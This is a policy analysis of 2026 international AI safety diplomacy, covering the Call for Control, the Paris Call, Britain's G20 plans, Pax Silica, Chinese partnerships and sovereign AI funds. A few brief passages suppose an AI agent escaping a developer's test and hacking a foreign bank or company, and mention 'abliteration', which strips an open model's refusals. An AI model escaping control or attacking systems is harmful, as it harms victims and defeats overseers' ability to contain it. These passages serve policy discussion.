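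The Call has a broad range of supporters, with the 21 September list including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as well as Finland and Norway. The signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and they warn against widening the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't. These positions may have helped attract governments that had seen safety as a concern for rich countries.

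However, only five of the G20's 19 member countries were on that list, along with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted the next day that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. With the UK, France and Japan, the group would have more expertise and a larger market. Several of Canada's closest partners had not signed the Call, but two days after it came out, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described his country as "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*.

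### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

President Macron took a different approach on 9 November by asking governments and AI companies to sign the same text. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part in the discussions, in Paris or by video. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were among the companies that signed. Google and Meta did not, although both had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States and China did not sign either, but that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

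The full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is more detailed than the Call for Control. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to building ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This usefully adds to earlier promises about testing before release.

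The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a few chosen evaluators a week with each model could probably sign without changing anything. It could also decide that a particular model needs no outside testing.

The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so what the promise requires depends on what each country's authorities have done. A developer operating in the EU has a law to comply with, but Britain still has no such law for frontier models, so the promise adds very little there.

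Open-weight models are another difficulty. The signatories want to keep the benefits of open models for research, but they acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not a copy that someone has downloaded and altered. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is therefore less effective for open-weight developers, some of which signed.

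Governments took on a few duties themselves. They agreed to offer secure channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation. They also recognised that the law should specify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. They responded cautiously to a summer of break-ins, agreeing to share information on incidents and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

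CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris declaration was too weak. The criticism has merit, since the text sets no shared limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to set their own limits and not to release a model that exceeded them. The Paris text refers to those commitments but does not strengthen them.

The companies' signatures are still useful because most of the governments that signed have no other way to obtain promises from OpenAI or Anthropic. If a signatory company runs a risky internal test without a way to stop the model, ministers and journalists can point to its promise. A government could also write the promise into law later, and the company would find it awkward to argue that it could not comply.

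### Which countries signed, and did Britain?

The counts differ because both statements stayed open to new supporters and governments published lists at different times. Burnham's UN speech set out a British plan, so it had no signatories.

| Statement | Source and date of list | Countries | Others | Is the UK listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September | 20 | European Commission | No |
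| Call for Control | Dutch government, as Stanciuc reported, 22 September | 21 | European Commission | No |
| Paris Call | Canadian prime minister's office, 9 November | 6 | 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | No |
| Paris Call | Government.nl, 10 November | 9 | 9 companies | Yes |

Aguirre says 22 countries support the Call for Control. He may have counted the 22 names on the first list, which include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the Commission's president.

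The UK did not sign the Call for Control in September, and published lists differ on whether it joined the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The simplest explanation is that these three joined late, since the Canadian page said its list was still being updated. But the Dutch list also leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, so at least one list may contain a mistake.

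Britain probably signed the Paris Call, but the evidence is mixed. The French hosts' version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the areas where participants wanted quick results. The Dutch version does too, but the Canadian one does not, which suggests that Canada published an earlier draft and makes the Dutch list of signatories slightly more credible. However, the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Burnham's part in the meeting without mentioning a signature, and a government that wanted credit for signing would normally have announced it.

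Burnham gave no direct reason for not signing the Call for Control, but said his G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others" and named Norway's proposal as one of them, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, suggested that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because of AISI's special access to American models. He called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and urged Burnham to sign.

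### Burnham's offer and Trump's answer

Before his UN speech, Burnham told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI because of its expertise and its relations with the United States, the EU and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that warnings from people who know the technology had made Burnham think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger". He also planned to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

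In the speech on 22 September, Burnham promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for transparency, access and safe development. He argued that elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI. He cited Britain's membership of groups including the Security Council and the Commonwealth as evidence that it could bring countries together.

A few hours earlier, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He said his government would encourage the technology and watch it through the Department of Justice. He had previously dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax.

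A broker can help two sides that both want an agreement but distrust each other. In September, however, the United States, one of the two governments Burnham most needed, said it wanted no agreement. There have been small signs of movement since. Bessent joined Macron's meeting in November, and when Burnham called for global "guardrails" on 30 November, he said he was borrowing Trump's phrase. The United States and China have also begun discussing AI with each other. But even if Trump accepts that AI needs some guardrails, he may still refuse to let an international body check American companies.

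China signed broad statements at earlier summits but has not signed either of the autumn's declarations. If Trump refused outside inspections, China would have little reason to accept them for its own companies alone.

### What can the signatories enforce by themselves?

The obvious precedent for going ahead without the great powers is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Canada and other countries agreed although the United States, China and Russia stayed out. Its members could achieve a lot by themselves by destroying their own mines. But most signatories of the Call for Control have no frontier models to restrain, so a treaty among them would mainly be an attempt to control other countries' companies.

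Middle powers can do this to some extent, because a government can set conditions for doing business on its territory. The table shows how much a government can achieve this way under five kinds of rule.

| Rule | What a government can do alone | What depends on the developer's home state |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Ban the sale of untested models in its market | Preventing release elsewhere |
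| Incident reporting | Require local organisations to report attacks on them | Getting records that the developer keeps at home |
| Liability | Let victims sue in local courts | Collecting damages from a company with no local assets |
| Shutdown during training or internal use | Regulate laboratories on its territory | Regulating laboratories elsewhere |
| Verification | Inspect local offices and data centres | Inspecting sites in the United States or China |

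A government acting alone has more power over the sale of a model than over its development. Suppose Norway required independent testing before any frontier model went on sale there. A Californian developer would have to allow the tests, delay its Norwegian launch or leave the market. But it could still train the model, use it internally for six months and sell it everywhere else. If the model escaped the developer's control during those six months, it could reach a Norwegian company over the internet without ever being sold in Norway.

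The Future of Life Institute's demands face the same problem. Aguirre wants every country to license frontier systems before development and again before release, and to make companies and their executives liable for serious harm. He also wants governments to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets and to halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. Norway could introduce the release licence and the market ban by itself. It could also pass a liability law, though it might struggle to collect damages or put a foreign executive on trial. But it cannot refuse a development licence to a laboratory in San Francisco or halt research there.

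Excluding a company from the market is the strongest of these powers, but a government that uses it also hurts its own citizens. When the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June, the UK and the EU lobbied to restore access. Companies will have reason to doubt the same governments if they threaten to ban a leading model. A threat from a small country alone would be especially weak, because the developer would lose few customers, while the country's hospitals and cyber defenders would lose a tool that attackers might still have.

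A ban would do even less about open-weight models from China. A government can stop its hospitals from using one and local companies from selling it, but a criminal can download it from another country.

National incident-reporting laws look more promising. Each signatory could require companies and public bodies to report serious attacks that appear to involve AI, using the same form and definitions. Governments could then notice that one model had attacked targets in four countries, even if its developer said nothing. They would still miss some cases, because victims often cannot tell whether an AI agent or a person attacked them. The developer's records could show which it was, so voluntary disclosure by developers is still important.

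Britain has more power than most of the countries that signed the Call, because Google DeepMind is based in London. Parliament could require the company to report incidents, protect staff who raise concerns and let inspectors into its British offices. Google might respond by moving its most sensitive work to California, and the US government might object to sharing some of the results. Even so, Britain is at least partly a home state for a leading developer, so its absence hurts the other governments more than most countries' absence would.

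Middle powers could also help by adopting binding rules before the great powers are ready to join. If a serious accident changed opinion in Washington, officials could adapt definitions and reporting systems that twenty countries had already tried. This is a reasonable argument for starting now, but it depends on those countries passing laws, because more declarations would not give them experience applying the rules.

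### Does a broker do better outside the coalition?

The best argument for Burnham's decision not to sign the Call is that he met Trump the day after it came out. If he had signed, he would have arrived as a supporter of a possible international institution that Trump was about to reject publicly. Britain also had more to lose than Norway or Finland, because AISI depends on early access to American models and Washington had already shown that it could cut off that access.

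But other friends of the United States signed the Call for Control and do not seem to have suffered for it. In November, Australia, Singapore and the UAE joined the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led agreement to protect sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). All three had signed the Call two months earlier. The UK also joined the Declaration. Trump's government may tolerate a mild statement from a country it wants as a partner, though it might have reacted more sharply to Britain, which was about to lead the G20.

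Staying out did not make Britain neutral either. Burnham called the UK "America's closest ally" in the same speech, and the two governments announced a military AI partnership that day. Britain's refusal to sign a Nordic statement is unlikely to persuade Beijing that it stands midway between the United States and China. China may still work with the UK because the UK chairs the G20, but it would have to deal with any country that held the chair.

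Britain also gave up some influence over the coalition. As a signatory, it could have pressed for a more precise text and gone to the G20 with more than 20 governments supporting the same position. Now it has to persuade those governments that its own standards will be at least as strong as the ones they asked for. If Britain weakens its standards to win over the United States, the signatories can say that it was never part of their effort.

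Jones proposed both signing the Call and offering to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply it. This seems better than the course Burnham took, because the signatories had committed to so little that Britain would have kept almost complete freedom to negotiate. If the Dutch list is right and Britain signed the Paris Call in November, Burnham seems to have decided that a broker can join a coalition after all. The Paris Call was easier for him to accept because two leading American developers had signed it and it did not propose a new international institution.

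### What Britain plans for the G20

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would be based on his four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

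The proposal for independent checks may be the most demanding. Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories, according to a transcript published by Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him. An expert inside a laboratory could notice that the company was giving its agents more freedom than it had told the public, which an evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss. The company would have to let the expert read internal records, and the US government would have to allow a foreign government's representative to see them. Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Putting experts inside laboratories will not help the public much if companies can remove what they dislike from an evaluator's findings.

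The fourth guardrail may divide the G20 in another way. Burnham wants developers to concentrate their models in the hands of "good actors" and keep them from bad ones. This is easier for a company that runs its model on its own servers than for one that publishes the weights. China and France both have important open-weight developers, and many poorer countries rely on free models, so the wording could lose him support from governments that otherwise want stronger rules.

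Chatham House has given Britain two pieces of advice that are hard to follow together. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, which increasingly see the need for it. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain can use the G20 to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board. A text that Washington would accept might offer middle powers little they don't already have, and one that satisfied them might drive Washington away.

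The government seems aware of the problem. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news site's summary of a Politico report, describes internal disagreements and a very tight timetable, and uses the phrase "coalition of the willing" in its headline. Such a coalition could adopt common rules even if some G20 members refused. The G20 went ahead without Washington in Johannesburg, but its declarations are not binding, so each country would still have to put the rules into its own law.

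Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Companies might then face one set of rules instead of 20. But Britain's law could have to wait for Trump's agreement, and other governments may ask why they should accept duties that Britain has not placed on the developer in London.

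British officials have told AI companies that they expect full visibility of new models, and have threatened to legislate if they don't get it. A short law requiring developers that operate in Britain to report serious incidents would be a sensible first step. It would not need American consent, and Burnham could offer its definitions to the G20 as a working example. The law would place few extra demands on companies that already disclose their incidents, so their reaction would also show how much regulation they are prepared to accept.

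## How do American and Chinese partnerships differ from those of middle powers?

The United States and China also offer other countries AI partnerships, and both can provide more than any middle power. The United States provides chips, models and investment, and asks its partners to help secure supply chains and keep sensitive technology away from China. China offers training and a seat in a new international organisation, while Chinese companies give away models that are close to the best American ones. In return, China gains customers and diplomatic support. The institute network and the autumn declarations have focused mainly on preventing a frontier model from causing a disaster, but this is not the main aim of either country's partnerships. Many governments, including Britain's, take part in more than one of these groups.

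### American exports and chip controls

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The "stack" is everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and cloud services to models, security and finished applications. The order invites groups of companies to offer complete packages to particular countries, and the US government can support these packages with loans and guarantees. A health ministry that wanted AI to read scans could buy the data centre, model and software together rather than from separate suppliers, but it would then find it hard to replace any one of them. The order's stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

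The United States also decides who can buy the most advanced chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell them to China. As Brookings notes, US rules also apply to some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology, so a Dutch or Japanese manufacturer may need US permission to sell it.

American rules on chip exports change often. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could import, exempting 18 close partners. These included the UK, France and Germany but not Poland, so the plan divided the EU. The Trump administration scrapped it that May. It also began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China that year, then reversed the decision. An ally that had turned away Chinese customers at Washington's request could reasonably have regretted it.

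A newer American rule affects data centres in other countries, where Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips that they could not import. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed an American licence since 19 November 2026. A middle power may therefore need American approval to serve some customers from its own data centres.

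### What Pax Silica offers and asks

Pax Silica is the State Department's main effort to organise partners around the AI supply chain, from mines to data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the UK among the seven countries that signed the founding declaration in December 2025, with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India signed in February 2026, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*, and ten more countries joined in a single week that June. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, while Brookings counted 24 in September.

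The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and commits its signatories to little, relying on verbs like "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" and respond to countries that flood markets with underpriced goods. The text never names China, though China is the obvious target. It calls trustworthy AI systems essential but does not use the word "safety" or mention testing models.

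For a middle power, the most attractive line in the Pax Silica declaration is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. This promise gives little protection. In June 2026, six months after Britain signed, the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. The order was still in force on 25 June, when the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined too.

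The EU had taken months to agree to Pax Silica. On 27 March France held up the Commission's request to open talks, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* says France called the pact colonisation. Euronews (2026) reported that France and several other countries wanted to know who would run it, how it fitted with the G7 and whether it would limit the EU's control over exports and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour.

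The Commission eventually satisfied the doubters. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to make its own rules. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. That assurance was probably a large part of the attraction, since the EU had agreed in a trade deal to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined individually, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

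Washington has announced funding for the initiative, but it is unclear how much it has spent. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had paid out. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, so that trusted shipments could clear customs faster. Applicants had eight days to apply, and the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, though, as the article notes, this does not prove the money was unavailable. Other plans include a training school with Stanford University and a zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies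 toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

Partners contribute land, power and water as well as minerals and factories. The Philippines has agreed to develop a manufacturing and data hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. It could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, by government estimates. More than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose Pax Silica, and activists say the hub could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

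The United States also wants its partners to regulate AI lightly. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Japan's foreign ministry has published a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which may be the same text. Its signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and say they will explore exporting their AI technology together. A signatory could still require developers to test models before release, since the statement is only a political commitment, but American officials could then accuse that country of breaking it.

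According to Asia Society, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". He would rather countries relied on strong partnerships with the United States. The State Department took a similar position in its draft letter on "duplicative initiatives", addressed to all 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described the letter as a warning to choose between the United States and China.

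However, the draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also cover projects that middle powers set up for themselves. An American official who disliked Burnham's planned G20 standards might call them duplicative, although Washington has not said this. The EU obtained an assurance that its own rule-making would be unaffected, and Britain would be wise to ask for the same.

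### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed a second, more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, the UK, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Indian news coverage, such as IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026), emphasised two of these signatories, India and Australia.

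The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration agreed on a common way to identify what they need to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It covers sensitive technology, which includes software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications systems. The signatories promise to cooperate in protecting both, enforce their own access rules more strictly and rely less on vulnerable suppliers. They also recognise the need to deal with economic coercion.

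Suppose a company in Bengaluru makes a part for cooling AI chips, and a Chinese state-backed investor offers to buy the company. India would still decide under Indian law whether to allow the sale. But the other nine governments could now expect India to examine the offer closely, and would have a forum in which to complain if it didn't.

That forum is not fully established yet. The signatories proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience. The State Department says the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", but Bureaucracy Times found that it does not specify how governments will carry out their commitments.

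The department's announcement is mainly about protecting AI technology from theft and disruption. It sounds more concerned with frontier risk than it is because it uses "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "advanced AI". None of the five groups is specifically about testing whether models are dangerous. The security group could still help with safety if it made models harder to steal, because a thief with a model's weights can train away its safeguards.

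Maxwell wrote on 16 November that Bloomberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days. Nine days later, *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper that belongs to China's science ministry, still counted only the original ten signatories. Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused them of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain.

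### What China offers

China has tried to appeal to countries outside that circle. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned at an AI conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the same conference China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the plan's 13 points concern spreading the benefits of AI through better infrastructure, data, standards and training. One deals with safety and calls for risk assessments, a system for testing models, and shared information about threats and emergencies. The plan also backs the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Like the American declarations, it is not legally binding.

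Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping launched in July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). It began with 29 founding members, slightly more than Pax Silica had at the time. The member counts overstate China's relative strength, because the American group includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment and memory that advanced AI chips need.

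Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese partnerships. It has good reasons to work with each country, since it has minerals that the United States wants and a long border with China. It was also an obvious target of the draft letter. China replied that making countries choose sides would hold back global progress, according to ChinaTechNews.

China was offering to help other countries build AI skills well before it launched the organisation. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on such help without a vote and with American support. China and Zambia later set up a group of countries at the UN to promote this work, and China has run workshops for officials from developing countries. A government with few AI specialists may find a workshop on running models more useful than another declaration on frontier risk. Britain's AI for Development programme offers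 some of the same help.

China's most widely used offer is open-weight models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Other countries can use these models without asking China for permission, and Brookings says their low cost weakens the commercial case for building general-purpose models from scratch. America's partners use them too. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the following month Singapore signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration.

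A Chinese model that a hospital has already downloaded will keep working even if relations with Beijing collapse, which is an advantage over American models that users reach through the cloud. But it may repeat Chinese censorship or contain unnoticed flaws, and China may not always supply the new versions the hospital would need to keep up. ChinaTechNews reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to Chinese models. American chip controls could also slow Chinese developers. A middle power that kept Chinese models in case Washington restricted access to American ones could then face restrictions from both countries at once.

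### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China also talk directly about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

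Trump and Xi went further in September 2026. After their summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel may prove more useful than the dialogue. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the US government had carried out the attack. A quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation, provided that the company had reported the incident to the US government and that Beijing believed the explanation.

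Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, but what they agreed there is less clear. Trump said they both saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). These statements are compatible, but neither specifies what developers should do.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this. The boldest promise from Shenzhen therefore rests on his description alone. Even if that description is accurate, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an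 officer switches the system on.

### The three approaches compared

| | American partnerships | Chinese partnerships | Middle-power cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Secure supply chains, sell American systems and limit China's access | Spread Chinese technology and gain influence over global rules | Understand frontier risks and gain more influence over how others handle them |
| **Membership** | By invitation; 25 Pax Silica signatories in August 2026 | 29 founders of the new organisation; open-weight models available to anyone | Changes with the subject; ten in the institute network, over 20 behind the Call for Control |
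| **What is exchanged** | Chips, models and finance for minerals, manufacturing and help with controls | Models, training and infrastructure for markets and diplomatic support | Test methods, research, warnings and some money |
| **Legal force** | Declarations are not binding, but American export controls are law | The Action Plan is not binding | Mostly none; the Council of Europe's convention will bind those that ratify it |
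| **Treatment of safety** | Mainly protects technology from theft and disruption | One of 13 points in the Action Plan | The main subject of the institute network and the autumn declarations |

The groups overlap a great deal. At least seven of the ten members of the institute network, including the United States, also belong to Pax Silica. Some governments have signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control, which they can do because the requests in the two texts differ. A government can protect its chip factories from spies and also want independent tests of frontier models. These aims would conflict only if Washington treated mandatory tests as a breach of the "pro-innovation" policies it promotes.

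American and Chinese partnerships differ from those of middle powers less in legal force than in the power behind them. A country that ignores advice from the institute network may find its results harder to compare with other members', whereas one that upsets the US government could lose access to chips. American partnerships therefore probably influence governments more, even though their texts are just as vague. Middle powers are freer to concentrate on safety partly because they have few AI exports to promote.

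### Can two powers settle frontier risk by themselves?

One view is that the rest of the world should encourage Washington and Beijing to make a deal and then stay out of the way. If both ordered their companies to stop training a dangerous kind of model, most work on it would stop. The Cold War offers some support for this view, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972 without Britain, France or China, which also had nuclear weapons.

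Countries other than the superpowers helped with nuclear diplomacy at different stages. Ireland began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for an agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The superpowers negotiated the main text, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. In 1976, Sweden proposed an international group of scientists to study how to detect nuclear tests from vibrations in the ground. Their work was ready to use when governments negotiated a ban on testing in the 1990s. The institute network could help in a similar way by working out how to measure models before the United States and China want a treaty. Its task is harder because other countries can't detect a training run from ground vibrations, as they can a nuclear test.

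A deal between the United States and China might also suit no other country. The two could agree to keep the most capable models for themselves, which might reduce the risk of misuse but would leave every other country more dependent on them. Or they could agree on rules for military AI but ignore criminals who use open-weight models to attack hospitals elsewhere. Middle powers therefore have good reason to want a say in such a deal, even if they cannot enforce it.

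Rivals do not necessarily need an outside convener, since Trump and Xi announced a dialogue at their own summit. Outsiders may be more useful for keeping AI under discussion when relations worsen, as the international summits can, and for giving each side a draft that did not come from the other. The United Kingdom got both countries to sign a warning at Bletchley, but nobody has yet shown that a third country can get them to accept inspections.

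Britain is also an awkward choice for that work because it belongs to the coalition that Chinese state media accuse of blockading AI. Switzerland, which hosts the next AI summit, might be an easier place for American and Chinese specialists to meet. Britain could draft a definition of a serious AI incident for the new US-Chinese channel, but Chinese officials would have to decide whether to trust a text from a government that had just promised to help keep sensitive technology from hostile actors.

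## Can middle powers gain leverage by pooling compute, suppliers and markets?

The United States has leverage in its AI partnerships because it can withhold chips and models. Middle powers could seek similar leverage by building frontier AI together, controlling something AI companies need, or setting conditions for selling to their citizens. They have made the most progress on setting conditions for sales. The EU has been able to fine frontier developers since August 2026, and by December it was reportedly preparing to investigate two of them. A joint laboratory to match the American ones would need far more money than any group of middle powers has offered.

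### Four strategies for sovereign AI

Chatham House's February 2026 paper defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. It describes four strategies: specialise, align, share and hedge.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Netherlands has done this through ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Chatham House advises governments to choose one or two such areas and block foreign takeovers of the companies that matter. It calls Britain's failure to keep DeepMind a major strategic loss. But in 2014 many people saw the sale to Google as a vote of confidence in British AI, and governments today likewise have to guess which small companies will matter in ten years.

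Alignment means committing to one superpower in return for its technology. The United Arab Emirates offered the United States capital, energy and a useful location, and got American models and data centres. An aligned country gets good technology quickly but has little protection if the superpower changes its mind. Chatham House therefore recommends written guarantees of access, with agreed conditions for suspending it. Britain had no such guarantee when the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June.

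Countries can also share money, computing power and bargaining strength. The EU does this through joint supercomputers, research programmes and common rules, although its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. Smaller groups may find it easier to agree. For example, the Nordic countries could build data centres together in their cool climate, and the Gulf states could jointly build data centres that use their cheap energy.

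Japan is Chatham House's example of hedging. It buys chips from Nvidia and cloud services from American companies, uses domestic firms such as SoftBank for telecoms infrastructure, and invests in Japanese-language models for government. Hedging requires skilled staff and contracts that let a government change supplier. A tax authority might insist that its software work with two companies' models, and test the second one every month. That costs more than relying on one supplier, and a country that mixes American and Chinese technology may make both countries' governments suspicious.

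Britain uses parts of all four strategies. It is closely aligned with Washington, shares research with other middle powers and wants more domestic suppliers. Its Sovereign AI fund is mainly an attempt to specialise.

### What the UK's £500 million can buy

Launching the Sovereign AI fund in April, Kendall said Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026). An investment committee chooses which companies to back, free from political interference. The fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in each, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). Companies can also get visa decisions within one working day and free time on public supercomputers.

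The British fund is worth about $675 million, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster of chips from xAI, another American developer, according to Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026). The fund would cover 16 days of that rent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the announced spending of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, at more than $100 billion a year. At that rate, the fund would last less than two and a half days.

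The computing power on offer is also small by frontier standards. A company can receive up to a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. A million GPU hours is generous for a start-up, enough to run 1,000 chips for six weeks, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would use that much in ten hours.

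A fairer test of the fund is whether it can help create a company that other countries depend on, because ministers did not set it up to pay for a frontier model. Its early choices include Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, which develops new learning methods. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) also lists Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, launched Isomorphic in 2021, so a small public stake in it probably does little to reduce Britain's reliance on American owners.

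If one of the fund's companies becomes important, keeping it British may be harder than funding its first few years. By April the fund had signed five agreements giving it the first chance to invest when a company next raised money. But a £10 million stake would not stop a foreign buyer from offering £1 billion. To block the sale on security grounds, ministers would have to use the stronger powers they gained in 2022, eight years after DeepMind was sold.

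### Building a frontier model together

On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It combines public computing power with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should begin in the second quarter of 2027 and puts the initial funding at over €1 billion, which is roughly what Anthropic pays xAI in a month.

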